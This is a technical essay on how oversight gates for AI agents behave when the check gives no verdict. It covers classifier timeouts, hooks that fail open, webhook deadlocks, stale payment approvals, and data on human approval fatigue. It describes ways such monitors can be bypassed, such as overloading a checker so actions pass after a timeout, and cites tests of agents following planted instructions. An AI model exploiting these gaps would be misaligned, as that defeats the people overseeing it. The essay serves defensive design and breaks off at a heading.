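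The limit on total blocks is less well justified than the limit on consecutive blocks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that any allowed action resets the consecutive count, while the total persists until it reaches its own limit. At an error rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce twenty wrong blocks, so a very long session could reach the total limit even if nothing had changed.

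An unattended run has nobody to prompt. The March version ended the process at either limit, but Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Ending the run discarded work unrelated to the blocked actions. Continuing gives a misdirected agent more attempts, although each one still has to pass the same gate. A run can also finish with part of its task undone, so whoever started it has to check.

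### Telling "not judged" apart from "judged unsafe"

As with the database deletion, an action that nobody judged is usually worth retrying, unlike one that was denied, so using the same "denied" message for both would mislead an agent. If the reviewer timed out on a test command, an agent that believed the command was dangerous might give up on testing or try a riskier workaround. An agent might also keep submitting a dangerous command after a real block because it believed the reviewer was merely offline. Claude Code's old handling of safety-filter refusals invited the first mistake, and three refusals in a row would pause auto mode as if the classifier had found three dangerous actions.

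Users also need to distinguish a denial from a missing verdict, because the remedies differ. If the classifier blocked an upload to a company server it didn't recognise, the user can add the server to a list of trusted destinations, but that won't help during an outage. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a dim line beginning "Not run" means the check had no usable answer, while a denial usually includes the name of the rule behind it, such as "Production Deploy". Before version 2.1.296, the message that the classifier was unavailable appeared as a red error. Since version 2.1.229, it has also included the type of failure, such as a timeout or a rate limit, where Claude Code can identify it.

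Claude Code tells the user less about some missing verdicts than about real blocks. When it blocks an action on a verdict, it shows a notification and adds the action to a list from which the user can approve a retry. It does neither when the safety filter refuses the review or the reviewing model's answer is unreadable. This limits the list to actions that the model has judged, but a user who checks only the list will not learn that other actions also failed to run. Until 3 November 2026, the main view showed nothing when a subagent's action received no verdict. Claude Code now shows a notice.

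### How OpenAI's Codex handles the same problem

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs inside a sandbox that limits which files and network connections its commands can reach. Actions within those limits need no review. To go beyond them, for instance to download a package or edit a file in another folder, the agent has to request approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a separate reviewing agent answers most of these requests instead of the user.

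The Codex reviewer sees the outputs of relevant earlier commands, which Claude Code doesn't send to its classifier. The Codex reviewer can also run read-only checks to find missing facts, though it rarely does. It could therefore look up which folder a deletion command refers to, whereas Anthropic's classifier would have to block the command and wait for a clearer one. But the Codex reviewer is also exposed to more text from outside sources.

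Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe. The action stays blocked after a timeout because it still needs approval to cross the sandbox boundary. After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

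Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. Because the second limit counts only the last fifty reviews, a long turn with occasional denials can continue. Any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials. Taken literally, this rule includes timeouts, so two denials, a timeout and two more denials would not reach the limit of three, though all four denials would still count towards the limit of ten.

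A user who disagrees with a denial can open a list of up to ten recent denials and approve a single retry of one exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval attached, but the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code similarly lets a user clear many blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of the code the agent may overwrite. This normally covers one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes, including the built-in one on sending private data to outsiders.

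### Whether asking the user is safer

Claude Code asks the user for approval when a conversation is too long to review or after repeated blocks. This may be less cautious than it seems. The user knows the project and can read the command, but developers who answer dozens of prompts a day tend to stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did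 not run even if approved.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after seeing fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, or about 5%. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%, so people clicking through prompts added very little to a working classifier.

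When the classifier gives no verdict on a command, escalating to a human reviewer should be compared with blocking the command. Suppose an unreviewed command has a 5% chance of being harmful, the harm would cost $10,000, and wrongly refusing a good command costs $20 in delay. On average, running the command costs $500 and blocking it costs $19. Escalating to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands and never refuses a good one costs $432, before counting the reviewer's time. With such a reviewer, the expected cost of escalating is much closer to that of failing open (running the command) than failing closed (blocking it).

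The study has important limits. Anthropic tested its own product, chose the commands, and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have approved commands more readily than a developer working on a company's live systems would, though knowing they were being watched may have made them more cautious. Anthropic also doesn't report a false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the harmful ones. The 0.4% error rate from March suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different actions.

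Prompts are also rarer in auto mode than they were for the testers, and people may read rare prompts more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% fits this. But even 17% early in a session is poor, so fewer prompts alone may not be enough.

Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. A model graded the sessions, and the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved each command by hand may have been doing riskier work.

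Approval rates are even weaker evidence of whether a reviewer is checking carefully. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, as would someone clicking by reflex. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many do click by reflex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it saw in a sample of the company's own use. Only a test with known dangerous commands can show whether a reviewer is checking carefully.

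In an illustrative sample from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

On constructed safety tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted, for instance by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of actions that followed planted instructions to run hostile code or send data out. That figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues judged most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. On a third test, the reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of harmful sequences.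 These results suggest that the reviewer catches most of what it should, though OpenAI was testing its own product. The tests don't show whether the reviewer does better than a user, because OpenAI did not give people the same cases.

Too many prompts also lead people to remove the gate. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about some shell command. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Asking the user whenever a verdict is missing may therefore result in fewer checks on commands that had been working normally.

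### What to ask a person

Anthropic's study measured quick decisions made during other work, which is different from an engineer checking a single change to a production system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. A fixed rule can force a prompt for a few chosen commands while the classifier handles the rest. The rule runs before the classifier, so the prompt appears even if the classifier isn't working.

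The classifier's mistakes suggest that questions about consent are good ones to put to the user. In March it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but was wrong about consent. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up" a set of code changes as permission to overwrite their history. The user knows best what they meant, and can answer a prompt such as "Did you want me to overwrite the history of this branch?" in a few seconds.

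When the classifier has given no verdict, the user has to find the danger as well as decide whether to approve the command, and the testers were bad at finding it. If the command can wait, it is better to deny it first, try to get a verdict by retrying the review or shortening the conversation, and ask the user only if that fails. The prompt should then state that nothing has reviewed the command and show exactly what the command would change.

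## Policy checks that let actions through when they crash or time out

Claude Code users can add their own checks alongside the reviewing model by writing hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at fixed points in its work. One kind of hook runs before each command and can block it. For example, a team might write a hook to block any command that deletes a folder. Claude Code passes the proposed command to the script, waits for it to finish, and reads its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends.

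According to Anthropic's hook reference, a hook script that returns exit code 2 blocks the command, and the agent receives the script's error message so that it can adjust. Exit code 0 lets the command move on to Claude Code's normal permission checks. By default, almost any other result is a "non-blocking error", and the command moves on as it would after a 0. These errors include exit code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, which many scripts return when they crash. They also include missing scripts, malformed output, and scripts that run past their time limit, which is ten minutes unless the user changes it.

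This default suits most hooks. Anthropic's guide suggests using them to reformat code after an edit or to send a desktop notification, and a broken formatter shouldn't stop work. But a hook that enforces a policy gets the same default, and how much that matters depends on what other checks are running. In auto mode, the classifier still reviews most commands after a hook has crashed. In the mode that skips permission prompts, a working hook can still block a command, so some users may rely on one as their main gate and lose that gate if the hook crashes.

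### A mistyped file path

Suppose the team saves its script as "check-command.js" but types "check-comand.js" in the settings file. When the agent proposes deleting a folder, Claude Code can't find the hook's file, so it prints a notice in the transcript with the first line of the error and lets the command continue. The same thing happens for every later command, so the policy never blocks anything. Anthropic advises users to watch for this notice the first time a policy hook runs, but this works only if somebody is reading the transcript.

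Since version 2.1.295, users can set "onFailure" to "block" on a hook. With the same typo, Claude Code now blocks the command and returns an error explaining that the hook failed and that this setting caused the block. It also blocks harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, so the team would probably discover the typo within a minute. The setting covers missing scripts, timeouts, malformed output, failed requests from hooks that call a web service, and any exit code other than 0 or 2. An unexpected exit code counts as a failure even if the script also printed an explicit approval.

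This setting misses some faults because Claude Code doesn't treat them as failures. A script can deny a command by exiting with 0 and printing a structured answer, which must start with a curly bracket. If the user's shell prints a greeting first, Claude Code treats the whole output as ordinary text, ignores the denial and lets the command continue without a notice. A script's check can also return 2 before a final step, such as uploading usage statistics, succeeds. The script then exits with 0 unless it is written to pass the 2 along. A policy script should exit with 2 as soon as its check returns 2.

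The default also depends on what other software is installed. On Windows, if Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a failed hook can block the command even when nobody has set "onFailure". Installing Git for Windows can reverse that, so a guard that used to block commands when it failed may start letting them through after a seemingly unrelated installation. Setting "onFailure" explicitly avoids the problem.

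Developers who build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software toolkit, can write hooks as callbacks, which are functions inside their program. These have different defaults. According to Anthropic's SDK guide, Claude Code blocks a tool call if the callback that runs before it times out. If the callback crashes or returns nothing, the call goes on to the normal permission checks unless the developer has set "onFailure" to "block". A callback that catches its own error and returns an empty answer doesn't count as failing, so Anthropic tells developers not to suppress errors in a callback that acts as a guard. If the installed version of Claude Code doesn't support the "block" setting, the session fails at startup, so developers can't rely on a setting that does nothing.

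### How a gate can prevent its own repair

Kubernetes, which runs applications across a group of machines called a cluster, has an explicit setting for whether a check fails open or closed. Its API server receives every request to change the cluster and can send each one to an admission webhook, a separate service that may alter or reject it. If the webhook returns no usable answer, the API server rejects the change under the setting "Fail" and continues without the webhook under "Ignore". Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives "Fail" as the default, the opposite of Claude Code's. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* gives a default time limit of ten seconds, after which the same setting applies.

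Failing closed is especially risky here because teams often run the webhook inside the cluster it guards. Kubernetes runs programs in units called pods. Kubebuilder's *Webhook bootstrap problem* describes a team that installs a webhook to check every new pod. When Kubernetes tries to create the pod that will run the webhook, the API server sends the request to that same webhook for approval. The webhook isn't running yet, so it can't respond, and the pod never starts.

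The same deadlock can appear long after a successful installation. If the machine running the webhook breaks down, Kubernetes has to create a new pod elsewhere, which requires approval from the webhook that just went down. If two webhooks check each other's pods and both go down, neither can restart without the other's approval. The same can happen with a webhook and the networking software it relies on, if the webhook also checks that software's pods. Open Policy Agent, the project behind the Gatekeeper policy webhook, warns that failing closed can leave a cluster in a state where "automatic self-healing is impossible".

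iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training course, draws on an outage at the company Jetstack. A webhook set to "Fail" lost the service behind it, and its scope was broad enough to include the changes needed for recovery. The API server rejected those changes along with everything else. The course's way out is for an administrator to delete the webhook's configuration, which removes the check from the whole cluster until someone restores it.

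It is better to exempt repair work from the checks in advance. Kubernetes divides a cluster into named areas called namespaces, and a webhook's configuration can exclude some of them. The Kubernetes documentation recommends excluding the webhook's own namespace, so that the webhook can always restart, and the namespace that holds the cluster's core components. It also recommends exempting the changes Kubernetes makes in response to an incident, such as marking pods on a failed machine as unready so that traffic moves elsewhere.

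An exemption also lets anyone who can create pods in the webhook's namespace bypass the check, so Kubernetes recommends limiting access to that namespace. A faulty exemption can also go unnoticed, because it does no harm until the webhook goes down. SysEleven, a hosting company, shows one that looks correct but excludes nothing, because it uses the label "name" instead of Kubernetes's "kubernetes.io/metadata.name".

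An AI agent's gate can block its own repair in the same way. If the service that approves commands has crashed and the agent proposes restarting it, the gate can't allow the restart without a verdict from the crashed service. The designer could exempt only that exact restart command, or reserve it for an engineer who doesn't go through the gate. Anthropic avoided a similar problem in Claude Code with some hooks that run when the agent tries to finish. Blocking at that point sends the agent back to work, so these hooks ignore the "block" setting. Otherwise, if a hook couldn't run, the agent would keep going back to work without being able to repair it.

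Kubernetes also offers ways to rely on the fallback less often. Simple rules can run inside the API server, so there is no separate service that can fail, and the project recommends this where possible. When a webhook only fills in settings, such as one that stops a program from running with administrator rights, the project suggests letting it fail open and validating the result with a second check. If the webhook is down, pods that already have the right setting still start, and the second check rejects the rest. The second check must still fail closed, because the protection depends on it.

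### Copilot Studio and Google's Agent Gateway

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building business agents, can send every proposed tool call to an outside threat-detection service. The service receives the user's message, the recent conversation and the inputs to the tool, and replies with "allow" or "block". It must reply in less than one second, according to Microsoft's developer guide. If no reply arrives in time, the agent runs the tool as if the service had replied "allow", which Microsoft's announcement of the feature confirms.

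Administrators can choose what happens when the service returns an error or doesn't respond in time. In Microsoft's prerelease administrator guide, the default is "Allow the agent to respond" and the alternative is "Block the query". The guide is inconsistent about whether "Block the query" covers timeouts. The setting's description includes them, but a note elsewhere in the guide states without exception that the tool runs after one second without a response. Pangea, a security vendor whose product connects to Copilot Studio, documents that the configured behaviour applies after a timeout. Administrators who choose "Block the query" should test it with a deliberately slow service before relying on it.

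Google's newer equivalent, Semantic governance policies, entered preview on 20 November 2026, according to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026). A company writes rules in plain English, such as a limit on refunds. Google Cloud's overview explains that a component called Agent Gateway intercepts each tool call the model proposes and sends it to a policy engine, where a language model checks it against the rules and the user's request. If either check fails, the engine replaces the tool call with a denial message.

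The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* sets "failOpen" to false. *Configure an authorization extension*, which covers the same setting for Google Cloud's load balancers, explains that false is the default and that request processing stops if the check times out or fails. It recommends false when security or integrity matters more than availability. In Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, the samples for other checks on Agent Gateway also set "failOpen" to false, with a one-second limit. Microsoft's default allows a checker about the same time but lets the action through when that time runs out.

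| System | Time limit | If no answer arrives | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code script hook | 10 minutes by default | The command goes on to normal permission checks | Set "onFailure" to "block" |
| Kubernetes webhook | 10 seconds by default | The API server rejects the change | Set the failure policy to "Ignore" |
| Copilot Studio threat detection | 1 second | The tool runs by default | Choose "Block the query", then test it |
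| Google Agent Gateway | 1 second in samples for other checks | Request processing stops | Set "failOpen" to true |

A fail-closed setting applies only when the gateway requests a verdict. Google's troubleshooting advice lists several causes of "no verdict at all", including a request whose web address doesn't match the pattern in the company's policy. A team might switch its agent to a different model provider and forget to add the new provider's address. The gateway would then not call the policy engine, so no check would fail and the "failOpen" setting would have no effect. Google tells customers to look in the gateway's request log to see whether it called the check.

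### The case for failing open, and the reply

People who build checks that fail open usually argue that a faulty check shouldn't stop everyone's work. Docs.rs' *claude-cli-sdk 0.5.1* documents a third-party toolkit for Claude Code that allows the action when a callback exceeds its 30-second limit, so that a faulty hook never blocks a session permanently. iximiuz Labs goes further, recommending that checks fail open unless the team can show that the checking service is more reliable than the system it guards, because a check bypassed during a rare outage does less harm than a cluster that rejects every change.

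Portal, a small open-source webhook project, replies with an argument close to Saltzer and Schroeder's point about which mistakes people notice. If a misconfigured check fails closed, an operator finds it "within minutes instead of months", whereas one that fails open is "silently absent". Portal accepts that failing closed makes the whole cluster depend on the webhook, so it requires at least two running copies when the webhook is set to fail closed.

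iximiuz Labs has in mind a working service that occasionally goes down, while Portal has in mind a check that never worked, like the hook with the mistyped path. If the service is down 0.1% of the time, failing open lets actions through unchecked for about nine hours a year. If nobody notices the broken hook for three months, actions go unchecked for about 2,200 hours. The case for failing open is therefore much weaker for a check that has never returned a verdict, and for a working check it depends on someone noticing quickly when the check stops.

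An alert helps if it reaches someone responsible for the check. Claude Code puts its notice in the transcript of one session, where the developer may scroll past it. A team that wants a hook to fail open could count missing verdicts across all its sessions and alert an engineer when the count rises, or when a hook that should occasionally block actions has blocked none for a month.

The argument that failing open is acceptable because outages are rare also assumes that outages are accidental. If the checker lets actions through after a one-second timeout, an attacker can get one through by briefly overloading it. For tools that send data out of the company or move money, running a second copy of the checker, as Portal does, is the better way to handle unreliability.

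SysEleven points out that a webhook set to "Ignore" with a time limit of 30 seconds may still block changes. The program that requested the change can time out before the webhook does, which ends the request before the API server can ignore the failure. A check meant to fail open therefore needs a shorter time limit than the program waiting for it.

### Breaking the check on purpose

The most reliable way to find out what a gate does when its check returns no verdict is to break the check and watch, which engineers call fault injection. Anthropic's reference describes a test for a hook with "onFailure" set to "block". The tester leaves the hook's script missing and asks the agent to run "ls", which lists the files in a folder. Claude Code blocks the command if the setting works, and otherwise the list of files appears. Using a harmless command is sensible because the gate may well fail open.

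One test covers only one fault. An Agent SDK callback that blocks on a timeout can still let an action through when it crashes, so a developer who tested only the timeout would draw the wrong conclusion. For the folder-deletion hook, a reasonable set of tests would be:

1. Propose a forbidden deletion in a scratch folder with the script working, to confirm that it can block.
2. Rename the script so that Claude Code can't find it.
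3. Make the script crash partway through.
4. Make it wait past a short time limit.
5. Make it print a stray line of text before a denial.

In each of the last four, the team should record whether the command ran and what the user saw. The fifth should fail even with "onFailure" set, for the reason given earlier. The fix is to change the script.

Vendors' own tests often cover only the case where the checking service is running. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* gives Copilot Studio customers a prompt that should always produce a block. This confirms that the service can stop an agent while it is working, but doesn't show what the agent does when the service is down. Copilot Studio's connection test has the same gap, since it checks that the service is reachable during setup. Google's dry-run mode logs verdicts without enforcing them,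 so it is useful for finding rules that are too strict but can't show whether the gate fails closed.

For a Kubernetes webhook, the test should include recovery. In a test cluster, an engineer can shut down every copy of the webhook, try one change the policy allows and one it forbids, and then start the webhook again. If it can't start, the exemption is missing or wrong. The test is worth repeating after upgrades and configuration changes, because a fallback can change without anyone editing the hook, as in the Windows example.

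### Alarms that wait for a person

A monitor that can raise an alarm but can't stop an action fails open by design, since the action continues until somebody intervenes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes training procedures that OpenAI announced in August. Automated tools alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run immediately.

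The written rule fails closed, because an unresolved alarm leads to a pause. But people have to carry out the pause, so training continues if nobody sees the alert or if nobody feels entitled to stop an expensive run. Even when everyone follows the procedure, the run can continue for an hour after the first detection.

In September 2026, OpenAI halted a training run later than it should have. In November, the company's "Managing frontier AI risk" described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This removes most of the delay between the order and the stop, but the system's value in an emergency also depends on how quickly a person or an automatic rule gives the order.

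A team could close that gap by giving the training job permission to run that expires unless a new all-clear renews it, say every five minutes. The job would then pause itself if the monitor crashed or an alarm stayed unresolved. False alarms would waste computing time, but a job that saves its progress regularly can resume from the last saved point.

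## A payment agent whose approval has gone stale

An insurance company lets an AI agent approve claim payments below 5,000 dollars without senior review. The agent approves a claim at 4,800 dollars and the payment joins a queue. Before it goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200 dollars, which only a senior reviewer may approve. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the claim has since changed. A gate that checks only whether an approval exists would still let the payment through.

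*Runtime Control for AI Agents* uses this example to specify a gate, called a controller, that treats the old decision as stale. The payment stays on hold and the claim goes to a reviewer.

### What the controller checks

The controller logs every event in a claim, and nobody can alter earlier entries. When the agent proposes a payment, the controller rebuilds the claim from the log. It checks the recorded facts, the exact action, the policy version in force, the approver's authority, the required evidence, and whether the company could reverse the payment. Fixed rules determine the outcome from these inputs without using a model, so the same log always produces the same outcome.

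The controller also stores a list of every input to its decision, such as the amount of 4,800 and the limit of 5,000. When the new estimate enters the log, the controller finds the amount on that list, marks the decision stale and decides again. The claimant's phone number isn't on the list, so changing it wouldn't make the decision stale. Once the senior reviewer has approved the claim, the controller checks all the requirements again, and the software that sends the money confirms that the permission is still current just before sending it.

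In this design, an approval is a recorded decision by a person or agent, while an allowance is the controller's current permission to act on it. The approval stays on file, but the allowance lapses when a listed input changes, and it doesn't return if the input changes back. If the estimate returned to 4,800 dollars the next day, the payment would still need a new decision. That seems right, since an estimate that changes twice in two days should be reviewed again.

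The controller has seven possible outcomes. It can allow the action, monitor it while it runs, require named evidence, escalate to a reviewer, pause until someone resolves a condition, or deny the action. The seventh, rollback, directs recovery after an action has taken effect. The paper matches these outcomes to eight ways a workflow can fail. Several of its examples come from a property insurance application, where "binding" means committing the insurer to the cover.

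| Failure | Example | Response before the action runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized commitment | A junior underwriter approves cover that needs senior sign-off | Escalate |
| Stale decision | The estimate rises after approval | Pause and decide again |
| Incomplete evidence | The agent tries to bind before a signed statement of values arrives | Require the evidence |
| Ungrounded assessment | The agent reports one problem when the file lists three | Monitor or escalate if reversible, otherwise escalate |
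| Prohibited commitment | Nobody may sell this class of insurance | Deny |
| Unclear rule | A policy change leaves a case under neither version | Pause |
| Narrative capture | The agent's summary replaces the facts it describes | None; the system must store facts and summaries separately |
| Bypass | Someone edits the payment database directly | None; the controller never sees it |

The paper's table of failures lists rollback as the response to a stale decision, but it also classes the commitment as irreversible. Rollback can't undo such a commitment, so the response above comes from the paper's separate table of responses for use before an action.

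The controller reads only its log. If the adjuster's system is down and the new estimate never arrives, the log shows no change and the allowance stays current, so the controller pays the old amount on a verdict that looks sound. The paper acknowledges this limit, and its guarantee holds only if every relevant event reaches the log before the payment goes out.

### The 42-case test

The paper tests the design on 42 hand-written event logs, 27 with failures and 15 without, using scripted proposals instead of a live agent. The gate used for comparison makes its decision once and does not re-evaluate it.

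In 15 cases, an event after the approval made it invalid. The controller caught all 15, holding 14 actions in time and ordering compensation for one that was already under way when the event occurred. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect under the comparison gate and one under the controller. The controller made more work for people, with 14 of the 43 proposed actions going to a reviewer, compared with five under the comparison gate. It also held one clean case unnecessarily because the amount had changed, even though it stayed within the same approval limit.

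A second test shows why the list of inputs matters. In five cases with 10 to 20 irrelevant events each, a version that treated every change to the case as relevant made 74 new decisions and needlessly cancelled five allowances. The version with the list did neither. However, the same people wrote the rules, the cases and the lists, and in real use someone will forget to list an input.

The main result was largely predictable, since a gate that never rechecks can't detect a change. As the paper points out, a simple check of the amount just before payment would also have stopped the 7,200-dollar claim. The controller's record is more useful when the amount stays the same. In the property example, a senior underwriter approves cover after reviewing three exceptions to the guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. A gate that checks only for a senior approval would find one and allow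 the binding.

### Time of check and time of use

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) credits a 1996 paper by Bishop and Dilger for the definition. In the classic attack, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, and the attacker swaps the file for a link to a protected one before the program writes.

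Agents are prone to this problem because the model has to read one result before it makes the next call. Lilienthal and Hong reviewed 66 simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work, and judged that 56 had a step that relied on an earlier reading still being true. In the messaging tasks, merging the reading and the later step into one operation cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Their automatic detector, which used GPT-4o, caught only 25% of the vulnerable tasks when given the reference solutions and 14% when given the agent's own plans. There is little other work on the problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on it.

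An approved payment may wait in a queue for days, so a faster tool call does little to keep the approval from going stale. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests numbering each version of an agent's authority. Suppose a trading agent queues an order under version 41. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The program that submits the order compares the two numbers, rejects the order, and requires a complete new authorization if anyone still wants the trade. Nobody edited the policy, so a gate that checked only the policy version would have let the order through.

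### What an approval must be bound to

An approval is bound to a detail if changing that detail makes the approval unusable. Each binding prevents a particular misuse.

| Bound to | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Exact action and payee | An approval for one claimant pays another |
| Amount | An approval for 4,800 dollars pays 7,200 |
| Policy version | The limit drops to 4,000 overnight and yesterday's approval still works |
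| Actor and authority | An agent with no right to pay claims picks up the approval |
| Facts relied on | The payment survives a withdrawn repair estimate |
| Expiry | A forgotten payment goes out three months later |
| Single use | A retry pays the claim twice |

In the last row, the missing evidence is about the payment itself. If the bank pays but its confirmation gets lost, the agent can't tell whether to try again. A unique payment reference lets the bank recognise a repeat, if the bank's system supports it.

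European law already requires part of this for many electronic payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires that the payer see the amount and the payee, and that the authentication code be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, which the payment provider may accept only once. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total and the list of payees. Read literally, this would let someone swap two payees' amounts without invalidating the code, so an agent's approval should cover each payment in a batch.

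The European code isn't tied to the reasons for paying. Muro, in *After 'Allow'*, describes a procurement agent whose 42,000-dollar payment to a supplier passes every check. Three minutes later the company places the supplier under fraud review, and two minutes after that the payment reaches execution. The amount and payee still match what was approved. Muro recommends recording which conditions an approval depends on and which of them must still hold when the money moves. A change to the supplier's fraud flag should stop the payment, but a new chief executive or headquarters need not affect it.

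Coding agents need the same binding for cached verdicts, which is why Claude Code can deny a command that a hook changed after review.

### How fast an approval decays

Suppose the estimate on a claim changes on average every 30 days and is equally likely to change at any moment. The chance that it has changed at least once after t days is:

1 − e^(−t/30)

This gives about 3.3% after one day and 20.8% after seven. The seven-day figure is slightly below 7/30 (23.3%) because some estimates change more than once in the week.

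Turning the formula around gives an expiry. If r is the largest acceptable chance that the estimate has changed, the approval should last no longer than:

t = −30 × ln(1 − r)

r can be set to the earlier threshold, D / (D + H). Suppose paying on an outdated estimate costs 4,950 dollars and holding a good payment costs 50 dollars. Then r is 1%, and the approval should expire after about 7.2 hours. If r were 5%, the approval could last 37 hours, and if it were 0.1%, only 43 minutes.

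Most payments depend on several facts, and their rates of change add up. With five independent facts that each change every 30 days on average, the 1% expiry falls from 7.2 hours to under an hour and a half. If only one change in five would make the payment wrong, the expiry returns to 7.2 hours. The clock should start when someone last confirmed the facts, because an estimate that was five days old when the agent approved the claim already had a 15% chance of being out of date.

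The assumption that facts change at a constant rate is often wrong. Estimates tend to change soon after an inspection, and policy limits may change on the first of the month, so an approval given the evening before can be out of date within hours. Estimates also don't always change independently, since a hailstorm can change thousands of them in one afternoon. When a fact is likely to change at a known event, such as the next inspection or policy date, a designer should make the approval expire then.

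The rate may be little more than a guess. Three changes in 90 days works out to one every 30 days, but the 95% confidence interval for the average gap between changes runs from about 10 to 145 days. The model is also no use against a fraudster, who can wait for the approval and change the bank details a minute later.

### Rechecking, expiry, notices and rollback

Suppose a payment goes out three days after approval and depends on one fact that changes every 30 days on average. The table compares the chance of making the payment after that fact has changed, using invented figures for the safeguards.

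| Safeguard | Chance of paying on a changed fact | If the source of the fact goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | The payment goes out |
| 12-hour expiry, renewed with fresh evidence | At most 1.7% | The payment can go out until the expiry |
| Change notices, 2% of them lost | 0.2% | The payment goes out, because silence looks like no change |
| Recheck one second before payment | 0.00004% | The gate has no verdict |

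Rechecking at execution is by far the best option while the source is working. It would have caught Muro's fraud review, and so would a prompt notice. An expiry short enough to catch a change within five minutes would be impractical for most payments. But a recheck makes every payment depend on the source, so the gate needs a fallback for when the source is unavailable. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) specifies a gate that denies the action if the policy is unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired.

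An expiry needs only a clock, so it keeps working in an outage, but a long wait requires repeated renewals. A payment that waits three days with a 7.2-hour expiry needs about ten renewals, and a person who has to approve the same claim ten times will soon stop reading it. It is better for software to reread the estimate each time and involve a person only if something has changed.

Notices can arrive within seconds and take few resources when nothing changes. But, as with the controller's log, the gate can't distinguish a lost notice from an unchanged fact unless the source also sends regular "no changes" messages. The gate can then treat a missed message as missing evidence.

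Rollback reduces H, the harm of a wrong payment. If the insurer can recover 90% of the money, H falls from 4,950 dollars to 495, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the approval can stay valid for nearly three days instead of 7.2 hours. But the average recovery rate can mislead, because recovery is least likely in the cases where it is most important to block the payment. An honest claimant may return an overpayment, while a fraudster will have emptied the account.

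The gate should require a successful recheck before an irreversible payment. If the source doesn't respond, the gate can hold the payment, escalate and finally block it, as with the database deletion. Where the payment system allows it, reserving the funds is a useful degraded action, because the company can release them later. Paying part of the claim is risky unless the 5,000-dollar limit applies to the whole claim. Otherwise, the agent could send 4,800 dollars now and the remaining 2,400 next week, and the claim would never reach a senior reviewer because each payment is below the limit.

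During an outage, the agent can still send small, recoverable payments based on the fraud service's last good answer, as long as that answer hasn't expired. If the service reported "clear" ten minutes ago and its status changes every 30 days on average, the chance of a change since then is about 0.02%. But an attacker who can block the service's responses could exploit this grace period, a problem web browsers had for years.

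### Why browsers accepted silence

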